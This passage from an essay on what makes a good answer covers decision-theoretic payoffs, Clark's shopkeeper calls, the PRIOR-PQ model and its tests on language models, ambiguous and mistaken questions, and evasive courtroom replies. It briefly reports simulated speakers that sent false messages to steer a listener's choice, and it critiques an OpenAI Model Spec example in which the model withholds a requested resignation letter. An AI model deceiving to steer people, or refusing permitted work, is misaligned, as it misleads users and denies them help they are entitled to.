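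"No, it closes at seven" also has a value of 0, because Ada was going to go later anyway. It is still a good answer, and she would probably be glad to have it. Payoffs can explain why one true reply is more useful than another, but they can't replace the definitions of "answer" that are based on the question's meaning.

We can also calculate what each question is worth before anyone replies. If Ada will learn the exact closing time, her expected payoff is 9, since she will get 6 in one case and 10 in the other three. Asking "When does the library close today?" is therefore worth 1.5 to her. The question she did ask is worth nothing if the answerer sticks to yes or no, because she goes later in either case. A different yes-no question, "Will the library be open at half past five?", is also worth 1.5, because she would learn from the answer whether to go now or later. An answerer who volunteers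 the closing time makes up for Ada's poor choice of question.

Suppose the reply also gives Saturday's opening hours, and that waiting until Saturday would be worth at most 4 to Ada because the fine keeps growing. Going now is better whatever the Saturday hours are, so they can't change her choice. If reading them subtracts 0.1, the longer reply is worth 5.9 instead of 6. But if Ada can't leave work before 5:30, she can't go now, and the Saturday hours could be the most useful line in the reply.

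Van Rooy stresses that the value also depends on the rule people use to decide. If Ada has no idea how likely each closing time is, she might cautiously choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. She would then plan to go now, since going later might get her nothing. "It closes at five" would be worth 0, because it confirms her plan, and "It closes at seven" would be worth 4, because it lets her go later instead. The two replies have swapped roles, although the library, the payoffs and the question are the same.

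Van Rooy's *Utility of Mention-Some Questions* applies the same reasoning to mention-some and mention-all readings. Once the tourist looking for coffee knows of one suitable café, learning of a second does little to improve her choice, but the wholesaler loses a possible customer with every café missing from the list.

### What shopkeepers said on the telephone

Clark had already found that people volunteer information in roughly this way. For his 1979 paper, a friendly-sounding woman telephoned 950 businesses around San Francisco, asked a question and wrote down the reply word for word. The people who answered didn't know they were in an experiment.

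One of the questions, "Do you close before seven tonight?", was very close to Ada's. Of the 30 shops the caller asked, 13% answered only yes or no, 57% answered yes or no and added the closing time, and 27% gave only the closing time. So 84% told her when they closed, though she hadn't literally asked. When she asked other shops "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?", nobody began with "Yes, I could."

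Clark also tested whether a stated purpose changes the reply. The caller asked 100 liquor stores whether a fifth of Jim Beam, a standard bottle of bourbon, cost more than $5. She first told half of them that she wanted to buy some bourbon and the other half that she had $5 to spend. For someone with exactly $5, a yes or no settles whether she can buy the bottle. Leaving aside a few replies that Clark couldn't classify, 50% of merchants explicitly answered yes or no when she mentioned only wanting bourbon, and 67% did when she mentioned the $5. The effect is modest and just reaches significance on a one-sided test. Knowing her budget didn't make merchants hold back the price, which about two thirds gave in either case.

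His study of restaurants gives much stronger evidence. The caller didn't state a purpose, but the wording of her question gave clues to it. Someone who asks "Do you accept Master Charge cards?" probably has that card and wants to use it, so "Yes" is enough. Someone who asks about "any kinds of credit cards" probably has several, and needs to know whether one of them is on the restaurant's list. Clark predicted from this reasoning which questions would get a list. Among restaurants that could truthfully say yes, these shares named the cards they took:

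| "Do you accept ...?" | Restaurants | Named the cards they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Master Charge cards | 32 | 6% |
| American Express cards | 20 | 0% |
| credit cards | 45 | 54% |
| any kinds of credit cards | 39 | 89% |

All 52 restaurants in the first two rows also took other cards, but only two mentioned it. The other 50 left out this related fact because the caller seemed to have no use for it.

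When the answer was no, the useful extra information was another way to pay. Of the restaurants that took no credit cards, 38% mentioned one, usually a personal check. None of the restaurants that said yes brought up checks. One restaurateur told the caller, "Uh, yes, we accept credit cards. But tonight we are closed." She hadn't asked whether the restaurant was open, but that mattered more to her plans for the evening than whether it took credit cards.

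### PRIOR-PQ: working out the purpose from the question

The restaurateurs seem to have inferred the caller's purpose from her question. *Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of reasoning about polar (yes-no) questions into a mathematical model called PRIOR-PQ. The model belongs to the Rational Speech Acts family, and its equations appear in an appendix to *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025).

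The model starts with an imaginary literal answerer, who replies to a yes-no question with a true "yes" or "no" and nothing else. The asker chooses a question by considering what this literal answerer would say. Let $D$ be the asker's decision problem and $V(D)$ its value, meaning the payoff the asker can expect from choosing with their present beliefs. After reply $r$ to question $q$, those beliefs change, and the problem becomes $D^{r,q}$. The probability that someone with problem $D$ asks question $q$ is

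$$P(q \mid D) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha_Q\big(\mathbb{E}_{w}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\,[\,V(D^{r,q}) - C(r)\,] - C(q)\big)\Big)$$

The inner part averages over the states $w$ that the asker considers possible and over the literal answerer's replies in each state. $C$ is the penalty for producing a question or a reply. The exponential makes better questions more likely without making the best one certain, and a larger $\alpha_Q$ makes the asker choose the best question more consistently.

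The real answerer hears the question and uses Bayes' theorem to infer the problem behind it:

$$P(D \mid q) \propto P(q \mid D)\,P(D)$$

A customer who wants wine would do better to ask about wine. So when someone asks for iced tea, the answerer infers that they probably want iced tea, or something like it. The answerer then chooses a reply:

$$P(r \mid q) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha_R\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(1-\beta)\,(-\mathrm{KL}) + \beta\,V(D^{r,q}) - C(r)\big]\Big)$$

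The KL term measures how far the asker's beliefs after the reply diverge from the answerer's, so its negative rewards replies that bring the two closer. The next term rewards replies that help the asker choose well, and the last one penalizes length. Apart from the length penalty, an answerer with weight $\beta = 0$ cares only about informing the asker, and one with $\beta = 1$ cares only about the payoff of the asker's choice.

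### Iced tea, blankets and credit cards

Hawkins and colleagues compared the model's replies with people's in three studies, two of which drew on experiments from Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*. In one experiment, 162 participants each read four of 30 short scenes and typed a reply. In a typical scene, the participant is behind a bar that serves soda, iced coffee and Chardonnay, and a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" Every scene offers a close substitute, a similar but less suitable item, and an unrelated one.

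To set the payoffs, the researchers asked another 453 people how happy someone who wanted one item would be to get another. Linglib, a code library that includes a simplified version of PRIOR-PQ, gives the average ratings. Rescaled to 0–10, they are 5.7 for the close substitute, 3.6 for the similar item and 2.4 for the unrelated one. The fitted model assigns 3.4 to getting nothing.

A rough calculation with these numbers shows why naming one item often beats listing them all. It assumes that the customer certainly wants iced tea and can decline whatever the bar offers, and that each item in the reply subtracts 1 point, which is close to the fitted penalty. It omits the small reward for informativeness. The last two columns of the table give the replies people typed, as reported by Tsvilodub and colleagues, and the full model's predictions, from Linglib.

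| Reply | Payoff for the customer | Payoff minus length | People | PRIOR-PQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, but we have iced coffee" | 5.7 | 4.7 | 52% | 62% |
| "No" | 3.4 | 3.4 | 20% | 22% |
| Offers soda | 3.6 | 2.6 | 18% | 14% |
| Lists all three drinks | 5.7 | 2.7 | 10% | under 1% |
| Offers only Chardonnay | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0% | under 1% |

The full list is worth no more to this customer than the iced coffee alone, because she will choose the iced coffee. The soda row also counts people who mentioned soda and iced coffee together. PRIOR-PQ gets the order of the common replies right, but people list everything at least ten times as often as it predicts. The researchers also chose the model's weights to match these replies, so the close agreement elsewhere is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

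People might offer iced coffee only because it resembles iced tea. The other 2023 experiment tried to separate resemblance from usefulness. It had 130 recruits and 12 sets of options, each with two backgrounds. In an example from Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins, *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*, a friend asks, "Do you have a blanket?" You have no blanket, but you could spare some bubble wrap, a pillow, a sleeping bag or a carpet. The friend needs the blanket for a sleepover in one version and to protect a large mirror during a move in the other.

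The pillow is the item most like a blanket, but only 10% of replies across the scenes offered the most similar item by itself. A third offered just the item that suited the purpose, such as the sleeping bag for the sleepover or the bubble wrap for the mirror. Another third offered some other mix of reasonable options. Only 3% listed everything, and 8% offered nothing. The question and the options were the same in both versions, so the purpose must explain why people's offers changed. The scenes stated that purpose, though, so participants didn't have to infer it from the question.

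The third study did test that inference, using three versions of Clark's credit-card question and 25 participants. PRIOR-PQ predicted a full list of accepted cards in 12% of replies to one version, and in 66% and 75% of replies to the other two. Linglib reports that participants also gave full lists far less often for the first version, and at nearly the same rate for the other two. Clark found the same pattern, but 25 people is a small sample.

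PRIOR-PQ is harder to use as a general recipe because one of its weights varied widely between studies. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each study, and $\beta$ came out at 0.96 for the iced tea scenes and 0.29 for the scenes with two backgrounds. Under the model, this means people cared almost entirely about the asker's payoff in the first set of scenes and mostly about informing the asker in the second. The tasks were very similar, so it isn't obvious why people's priorities would change so much. The weight may be compensating for something the model leaves out.

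People's explanations give the account some independent support. Tsvilodub and colleagues showed 50 people replies like "No, but we have iced coffee" and asked why the speaker had mentioned that item rather than another. People referred to what the asker wanted in 43% of the explanations, and to a feature that served the asker's goal, such as being a cold drink without alcohol, in another 20%. They cited general similarity in 21%.

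### Language models on the same questions

In 2023, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the same scenes to the language models of the time, including GPT-3 and the original ChatGPT. Most of them often listed everything. The researchers tried giving GPT-3 a worked example from another scene, with a sample answer, an explanation of why an option was relevant, or both. These are its results on the scenes with two backgrounds:

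| Who replied | Only the item that suits the purpose | Everything |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 3% |
| GPT-3, no example | 6% | 42% |
| GPT-3, explanation only | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-3, sample answer only | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-3, both | 45% | 9% |

The explanation helped GPT-3 find the right item, but GPT-3 still listed every item in 39% of its replies. A single sample answer stopped this. GPT-3 could evidently pick out the right item, and whether it listed everything depended heavily on the kind of reply it had been shown.

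Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025) combined PRIOR-PQ with a newer model, GPT-4o-mini. PRIOR-PQ requires someone to specify the possible purposes, replies and payoffs for every scene, which is impractical outside an experiment. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to supply some or all of these parts, then combined them with ordinary probability calculations. They compared the resulting mix of replies with the human one using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

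GPT-4o-mini judged payoffs well, and its ratings correlated at 0.92 with people's. It was less reliable at checking whether a longer reply was true in the scene, and the versions that relied on it for this predicted too many irrelevant offers. Even so, the version that used it for almost every part matched people about as well as the original PRIOR-PQ. GPT-4o-mini matched people less well when it was asked for a reply in one go, with a single worked example of the reasoning. The extra steps also used more computation, which might explain some of the improvement.

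Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model, without PRIOR-PQ. Spreading replies evenly over the five categories gives a distance of 0.154 from people. Without a sample answer, the small, medium and large versions all did worse than that, at 0.17, 0.39 and 0.28. Adding one brought the largest down to 0.15 but made the smallest slightly worse. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones had replaced them by late 2026. The results are still useful because they show that the models could already tell which substitute a customer would like but didn't reliably leave out the others.

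### When the answerer guesses the wrong purpose

Extra information helps only if the answerer has guessed the asker's purpose well enough. Suppose the librarian guesses that Ada wants to study this evening and tells her about the late reading room at another branch. This would help a student, but for Ada it is padding, even though the librarian had a sensible reason to include it.

Even people find guesses like this hard. When Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 35 participants to suggest three possible goals behind each question, only 35% of the suggestions were about getting the item itself. Another 42% were more specific, such as getting it for a friend, and 17% were about finding out more generally what was available. GPT-4o-mini's suggestions were plausible but less varied, and they less often included social reasons, such as getting the item for a friend.

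PRIOR-PQ could also give the wrong result for Ada. It assumes that people tend to ask questions that would help them even if answered literally. Ada's question doesn't fit this assumption, because a bare yes or no is worth nothing to her, while the same answer to "Will the library be open at half past five?" is worth 1.5. An answerer who trusted the model would therefore think it somewhat more likely that six o'clock matters to her, perhaps because she is meeting a friend who leaves work when the library closes. But she may have picked six only because it is a common closing time. The model allows for some poor questions but doesn't explain why people ask them.

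An answerer who is unsure can weigh the possible gain from a detail against the effort of reading it. Suppose the Saturday hours would be worth 3 to someone who can't come today and nothing to anyone else, and the effort of reading them counts as 0.1 for everyone. Including them is worthwhile on average if more than one asker in 30 can't come today. Many other details might meet such a low threshold for other groups of askers. An answerer who includes them all will produce a long reply in which most readers find only one or two useful lines. So helping people whom the answerer can't tell apart from Ada means giving her some padding, unless the answerer could easily ask a follow-up question.

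Some extra facts are useful under many different guesses. If Ada's payoff from going now were 7 instead of 6, she would go to the library now after hearing only "No", because going later would have an expected payoff of only 6.67. The usefulness of "No" therefore depends on a small difference in payoffs that the answerer can't see. If she heard "It closes at five", she would go now in both cases, and that answer would also help the person meeting a friend. This is a more exact version of Grice's advice to prefer details that let the hearer answer a wide range of further questions.

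*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) uses simulations to show what can happen when a speaker concentrates on one decision. A simulated listener chooses among three objects whose value depends on their shape and color. The speaker knows what each shape and color is worth, and can send one message about a single shape or color. The simulations cover every set of three objects from a collection of nine.

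| Speaker's aim | True messages | Listener's payoff in this choice | Average payoff across all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| A good choice here | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The speaker that aimed for a good choice more than doubled the listener's payoff, but mostly by exaggerating or sending other false messages. If the listener then used the same message for other choices, the advantage disappeared. When the speaker planned for a larger set of choices, it became more truthful and the listener did better across them. The simulated listener believed every message literally, which real people don't do, but the same problem could arise for Ada. The false reply "It closes at half past four" would get her to the library now just as surely as the truth, but it would mislead her if she later told a colleague when to go. PRIOR-PQ avoids this by allowing only true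 replies.

Another weak point is that PRIOR-PQ's penalty for length represents the effort of producing a reply, not the time Ada spends reading it. The two usually rise together when a person is typing. Participants in the 2023 experiments couldn't copy and paste from the scene, and Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people may have listed everything less often than the models partly because typing takes effort. If so, some of the brevity in the human replies came from people saving themselves effort rather than from consideration for the reader. Typing effort doesn't limit a language model's replies, so something else has to make it stop after the iced coffee.

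## What should an answer do when the question is unclear or mistaken?

Ada's question about six o'clock was clear and contained nothing false. Other questions have several readings, assume something false, or ask about a plan that won't work. A literal answer to any of these can be true and still mislead the person who asked.

The answerer can respond to the most likely reading of the question, cover every plausible reading, ask for clarification, or correct the question first. Each option has a different drawback for the asker.

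### Choosing between readings

Suppose the town has several library branches and Ada asks, "When does the library close?" Say that answering a clarifying question adds 1 point of inconvenience for her. If she gets the hours of the wrong branch and doesn't notice, she walks to a locked door, which adds 10. If the reply names the branch, she notices the mistake and asks again, which adds 2. Each extra closing time she reads adds 0.1. The last column is for a different kind of question, with two interpretations that each take a page to answer. Reading an unneeded page adds 3.

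| Policy | Two branches, 90% sure which | Twenty branches, all equally likely | Two page-long answers, 90% sure which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess without saying so | 1.0 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| Guess and name the reading | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Cover every reading | 0.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Ask back | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why no policy is best everywhere. Covering every reading is practical when each one takes a line, and asking is worthwhile when the answerer has little idea what she means. Saying which reading the answer assumes takes only a word or two and makes a wrong guess much less harmful.

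OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) describes how the company wants its models to behave and includes sample replies marked as compliant or as violations. In one example, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The compliant reply lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and invites the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. Asking first whether they mean New York or Minnesota is a violation. But when a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, assuming they mean the San Francisco baseball team is a violation, because they might mean the New York football team or a Japanese baseball team. The model should ask which team they mean, unless it remembers that the user supports San Francisco.

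The two verdicts are compatible if "Rochester" is much more likely to mean the city in New York and none of the three teams is clearly the most likely. With three equally likely teams and the penalties above, guessing and naming the team has an expected penalty of 1.33, compared with 1 for asking, so the choice is fairly close. OpenAI's general rule is that the model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. When a program will use the output directly, the model should go ahead despite some ambiguity, since there may be nobody to reply.

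### The hidden contrast in a why-question

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied, "Because that's where the money is." The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of leaving them alone, but Sutton explained why he chose banks over other places to rob.

Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, use this exchange to show that explanations depend on a contrast. A full explanation has the form "$E$ happened instead of $E'$ because of $C$ instead of $C'$." People seldom state $E'$, which philosophers call the foil, so the answerer has to infer it. If Ada asks why the library closes at five, she may want to know why it isn't staying open until six as usual, and "They are short-staffed today" answers her. If she wants to know why it closes at five when the post office stays open until seven, she needs to hear about the library's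 budget or its normal hours.

Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people infer the foil. They gave 200 people, split into four groups of about 50, the same 15 vignettes, which were three versions each of five scenarios. In one version, only Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning works better than the window, and the air outside is hotter than the air inside. Then Sally opens the window, and someone asks why. One group chose what the questioner meant: why Sally opened it and not Frank, why she didn't leave it closed, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

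The other groups never saw the why-question. One group picked what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another picked the alternative closest to what happened, and the last picked what could have happened instead. For each option, the researchers correlated the share of each group that picked it with the share of people who chose it as the foil. The correlations were 0.58 for what could happen next, 0.62 for closeness and 0.82 for what could have happened instead.

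People seem to revise what they think was likely once they know the outcome. Before Sally acts, Frank seems like the one who will do something about the heat. After she opens the window, a reader may infer that she was hot too or wanted to help him, and the question becomes why she didn't use the air conditioning. The evidence is limited because answers about what could happen next and what could have happened instead correlated at 0.86, and participants chose from three foils that the researchers had written.

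The researchers gave four language models the same task, sampling each model 50 times per vignette. Each model's most common foil matched the most common human choice in 12 of 15 vignettes for Llama-3.1-70B, 10 for GPT-5.2, 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Picking at random would match about 5. The models had to reply with a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning. OpenAI has also released several newer models since GPT-5.2. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that chatbot users may need to state the foil themselves. Sutton's answer would have been much harder to give if he had been asked, "Why do you rob banks instead of earning a living?"

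An answerer who is unsure which foil the questioner has in mind can often cover two in two sentences. Asking for clarification may take longer and could sound evasive to the questioner.

### People pick a reading, models cover most of them

On the Reddit forum r/NoStupidQuestions, one user asked whether chiropractors are considered doctors. Another answered that chiropractors don't go to medical school and that their title is more of an honorary one. The asker then said they had been wondering whether chiropractors can prescribe medicines.

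Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed*, studied 500 exchanges, each with a question, an answer and the asker's reply. They deliberately sampled 400 in which the reply indicated that the answer had missed the point, and 100 in which it indicated that the answer had helped. Four linguists, who didn't see the reply, wrote out the question that the answerer had apparently answered. Three others used the reply to rewrite the question as the asker had meant it. One person asked why the TI-84 calculator is still so "huge" when a phone can do much more. The answerer took "huge" to mean popular and explained why teachers like the calculator, but the asker meant bulky.

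To measure how unclear each question was, the researchers had GPT-4o and a smaller model, Gemma, list its possible readings, and then merged the near-duplicates. Another model checked which of these readings each comment in the thread answered. The researchers weighted every comment by its upvotes and added up the support $S_i$ for each reading $i$. They then converted the totals into shares:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

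Their measure was the entropy of these shares, which is low when answerers agree on one reading and high when they don't. But the exponential exaggerates small leads, so a reading with five more upvotes than another gets a share about 148 times as large. As a check, two people rated how likely each reading was for the 50 questions with the lowest entropy and the 50 with the highest. Their ratings were also more spread out for the high-entropy questions.

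The researchers then asked 12 models, all released by the end of 2024, to answer each question in at most five sentences. The average model answer addressed 77% of the listed readings, compared with 44% for the average human answer. Individual models ranged from 75% to 80%. For 84% of the questions, the models' combined answers covered every reading in the combined human answers. But when people emphasized the same reading, the models tended either to settle on a different one or to stay spread across several. For example, people mostly took "Why can't I get drunk?" to be about how the asker was drinking, while the models brought up the legal drinking age and medicines that interact with alcohol.

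Some of the gap may come from the study's design. Models wrote the list of readings, and one of them, GPT-4o, was also among the models tested. Annotators judged only 76% of a sample of the readings reasonable, so the models got credit for some readings that nobody was likely to mean. Human answerers could also see any text below the question's title, which the models didn't get. A person on Reddit can answer one reading and leave the rest to others in the thread, while someone using a chatbot usually gets one reply.

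*DiscoTrace* (Srikanth, Boyd-Graber and Rudinger, 2026) makes it harder to attribute the difference to the habits of one forum. It represents an answer as a sequence of rhetorical moves, each paired with the reading of the question that it addresses. Applying this method to answers from nine human communities showed that the communities prefer quite different ways of building an answer. Language models showed no such variety, even when prompted to follow a particular community's guidelines. The models also consistently addressed readings that the human answerers chose to leave out, which suggests that an answer need not cover every possible reading.

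In the Reddit threads, people often worked out the question together over several turns. Srikanth and colleagues found that askers replied to a larger share of comments when the question was less clear, with a correlation of 0.44. When they replied on the least clear questions, askers were more likely to say that the answer had helped. Sometimes it helped by addressing something the asker hadn't considered. When someone asked about the resting position of the tongue, one answerer related it to the speaker's native language, which wasn't on the list of readings.

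A clarifying question can fail when the asker doesn't yet know what they mean. For example, someone asked whether literature can be about something other than humans, and an answerer asked whether they meant that people can write biology textbooks. The asker thought they might be asking whether a biology textbook can be literature, but wasn't sure. In such cases a trial answer may help more, because it gives the asker something definite to accept or reject.

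Models may not ask questions often enough to find out what a user means. *How Do LLMs Ask Questions* says that language models are known to ask questions only rarely. The paper compared six families of models with people on Reddit and found that the models concentrated on a narrower range of question types. Prompting often added new biases instead of making the models' questions more like people's.

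### When the question assumes something false

Suppose Ada asks, "Why does the library close at six today?" It actually closes at five, because it is short-staffed. Replying only "They are short-staffed" is true and explains the early closing, but it leaves her thinking the library closes at six, so she will arrive at 5:30 and find the door locked. The same remark made her doubt the six o'clock closing when she asked whether the library closed then, but here it seems to confirm it.

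Linguists call what a question takes for granted its presupposition. Ada's question presupposes that the library closes at six, and each complete answer would give a reason why it does. The library doesn't close at six, so no reply can be both true and a complete answer. "Who is the king of France?" has the same defect, because France has no king.

Answering the most likely reading is the worst policy here, because Ada's question is clear but mistaken about the closing time. Covering several possibilities is a little better. "On normal days it closes at six because of the budget, and today it closes at five because of staffing" contains the correction, but she may stop reading before she reaches it. Asking "Where did you see six?" delays her answer by a turn, though it makes sense if the answerer is also unsure and she may have read a newer notice. Correcting her first is quickest, since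 one sentence can hold both the correction and the explanation: "It closes at five today, because they are short-staffed."

An answer can correct a mistaken assumption and still miss what the asker needs. In another exchange from Srikanth and colleagues, someone asked for the healthiest type of water to drink, and an answerer replied that water is water, as long as it is safe. This reply rejected the assumption that some types are healthier, but the asker had heard that tap water can contain small amounts of radiation and wanted to know whether bottled water was safer. If the answerer had known where the assumption came from, they would have recognized this worry.

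Some mistakes don't need correcting. When a user writes that Massachusetts is their favorite state, OpenAI counts pointing out that it is officially a commonwealth as a violation. The correction is true but irrelevant to what the user wants. But Ada's mistake about six o'clock matters because she will act on it.

The question "So you know how the Earth is flat?" consists only of a mistaken assumption. The compliant reply gives the scientific consensus and asks why the user raised the topic. If the user then insists that the Earth is flat, the model should only repeat that scientists disagree with the claim, and not try to persuade the user.

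A question may also rest on an unconfirmed assumption. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The compliant reply mentions reports of interest, suggests possible reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. Going straight to the reasons is a violation, as is dismissing the matter as speculation. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 18, 2026 update to the Model Spec clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises".

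### When the plan won't work

Suppose Ada asks, "Which bus gets me to the library by half past five?" "The number 12" is a true and complete answer, and her question assumes nothing false about buses. The answer is useless to her only because she wants to return a book and the library closes at five.

We can't identify this problem using the definitions based on partitions, but we can using her decision problem. With the payoffs used earlier, the bus number alone is worth nothing, because it doesn't change her plan to go later, while the closing time is worth 6. But the answerer has to guess why she is going, and if she is meeting a friend on the library steps, she needs only the bus number.

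If Ada is meeting a friend, a reply that gives only the closing time doesn't tell her which bus to take. Asking why she wants to go takes a turn and may seem nosy. "The library closes at five today, but the number 12 gets there by half past" works whether or not she needs the library to be open. The warning is short enough to be worth including even if she probably doesn't. It should come first because she might leave for the bus stop as soon as she has the number.

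OpenAI gives a similar example in which a user asks a model to add type annotations, which label the kinds of data a program handles, to a function meant to find the smallest number in a list. The function starts from zero and looks for anything smaller, so it wrongly returns zero for a list of positive numbers. In a chat, the compliant reply adds the annotations and points out the likely bug. If a developer has asked for only the modified code, the model should leave the bug in and not mention it. Quietly fixing it is a violation, because the developer didn't ask for that change and might not notice it. This makes the model's output predictable, but the developer gets back code with a bug that the model may have spotted.

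OpenAI treats a request for a resignation letter differently. In its example, a user who is tired of missing promotions wants to quit tomorrow and asks for help with the letter. OpenAI counts drafting it straight away as a violation. The compliant reply leaves out the letter, reminds the user that they had earlier called saving for a home and a stable income a priority, and offers other paths to consider.

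It isn't obvious why the user with the faulty code gets the work and a warning, while the user who asked for a resignation letter gets only a warning. Quitting is harder to undo than running a bad function, which might justify more caution, but the user could read a short warning above the draft before sending it. The compliant reply also relies on an old remark about savings, which may no longer reflect what the user wants. If the user has already thought it through, they need at least one more turn to get the letter.

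### Conflicts in the developers' instructions

The resignation example also sits awkwardly with other parts of the same document. OpenAI wants models generally to comply with requests without questioning them, and to prefer a complete email or working code over something the user still has to finish. It also wants them to raise a concern when a request seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals. Similar conflicts affect how literally a model should read a question, how much it should volunteer and how long the reply should be:

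| Choice | Reason to do more | Reason to do less |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | Consider "the underlying intent and context" | Help "without overstepping" |
| Volunteering facts | Don't withhold what would "materially change the user's understanding" | Assist "without over-explaining or diagnosing" |
| Length | Be "thorough and detailed" | Avoid "uninformative or redundant text" |

Two of the sample questions show how the advice on length is supposed to work. When a user asks for the capital of France, "Paris is the capital of France" is compliant, while a paragraph about the country that eventually mentions Paris is a violation. The user should get "a direct answer rather than a list of facts". But when a user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, a bare "about 100" is a violation because it lacks an explanation. The user can't judge the estimate without the assumptions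 behind it. In both cases the answer should come first.

OpenAI settles some conflicts by ranking its instructions. The model can override guidelines, the lowest rank, based on hints in the conversation, but it needs an explicit instruction to override a user-level default. Being thorough but efficient is a guideline, while not misleading by omission is a user-level default. So if Ada writes in clipped phrases, the model can take the hint and shorten its reply, but it can't leave out a fact if doing so would mislead her.

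OpenAI's advice to give shorter replies to simple factual questions is also a user-level default, so it has the same rank as the rule about omissions, and ranking alone doesn't settle Ada's bus question. Whether the reply should include the closing time depends on what counts as a material change in her understanding, which the model has to judge by guessing why she is going.

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution, which it treats as "the final authority on how we want Claude to be and to behave". Anthropic says the constitution explains the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them, and gives advice on difficult tradeoffs such as balancing honesty with compassion. A model that understands the reason for a rule might better handle a question that no example covers, but its decisions may be harder for users to predict. OpenAI gives predictability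 as one of its reasons for writing down default behavior.

Written instructions don't guarantee the behavior they describe. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in public use don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well they follow it. The company has also kept adjusting its models' style. It says that a February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant made the model put the most important information first more reliably, and that a May update to GPT-5.5 Instant reduced the number of overly long replies.

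## When is a reply full of content still not an answer?

Putting the most important information first helps only if the reply contains what the asker wanted. Even if the paragraph on how libraries set their hours opened with its main point, stayed short and was entirely true, Ada still wouldn't know when the library closes.

There is a simple test for replies like this. Suppose Ada believes everything in the reply. If she is then exactly as unsure about her question as she was before, the reply is a non-answer. In terms of the partition, reply $r$ is a non-answer if, for every cell $c$ of her question,

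$$P(c \mid r) = P(c)$$

The test assumes that Ada believes the reply. Otherwise, "It closes at five" would fail the test when it came from someone she distrusts, even though the problem is the speaker and not the reply. The test also assumes that she is unsure to begin with. If she already knows that the library closes at five, hearing it again changes nothing, but it is still an answer. The test compares the probability of each cell rather than the entropy, because entropy can stay the same even when her beliefs change a lot.

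Wording plays no part in the test. "Today the library closes at today's closing time" repeats most of the question and rules out nothing.

### Replies that are easy to confuse with non-answers

Suppose Ada asks when the library closes today, and starts out thinking that five, six, seven and eight are equally likely.

| Reply | Her chances for 5, 6, 7 and 8 afterwards |
|---|---|
| "Closing times depend on budgets and staff rotas" | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
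| "I don't know" | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| "Before seven" | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% |
| "They are short-staffed today" | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% |
| "When the post office does" | 100% for one time if she knows the post office's hours, otherwise unchanged |

"I don't know" changes Ada's probabilities no more than the remark about budgets does, so the test alone can't separate the two. But when she hears "I don't know", she can tell at once that she has no answer and can ring the library instead. After a paragraph on budgets, she may wonder whether she missed something. "I don't know" also settles whether this person can help her, which she had reason to ask. If the answerer doesn't know and has no useful clue, it is the best reply available.

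"Before seven" is a partial answer. The last two replies are indirect, and Ada needs another fact to get an answer from them. With the staffing remark, she also has to assume that the answerer meant her to draw the conclusion.

### When the listener can't trust the hint

That assumption is risky in court. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who asks a flight attendant whether she ever falsified reports on in-flight safety. She replies that, to her knowledge, a colleague once "corrected" such a report. A listener who thinks she is cooperating will hear a denial, because otherwise it would be odd to bring up the colleague. But her reply could be true even if she had falsified reports herself. If evidence of that turns up later, she can point out that she never denied it.

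So a reply that hints at the answer settles the question for a trusting listener but not for a wary one. Between friends, it is reasonable to count what the speaker hints at as well as what they say. When the two sides want different outcomes, it is safer to count only what the speaker has committed to.

Zheng and colleagues collected 3,325 question-answer pairs from cross-examinations in three American trials held between 1994 and 2006. In one trial, a prosecutor asked an expert witness how many states and how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. The witness replied that no state ever had, which fully answered the question about states but left out courts. When the prosecutor asked again about courts, the witness described a case in which a court had rejected a line of testimony that his own would have supported.

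Zheng and colleagues also had language models judge such replies. GPT-4o rated the flight attendant's reply as uncooperative and damaging to her case, on the grounds that evasiveness looks suspicious. The researchers count this as a mistake because the reply helps her by implying a denial. That is debatable, since a real jury might also hold the evasiveness against her. Across their tests, larger models agreed more closely with people, but models trained to reason at length often did worse, especially at recognizing how a reply had hurt the speaker.

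### How researchers classify evasion

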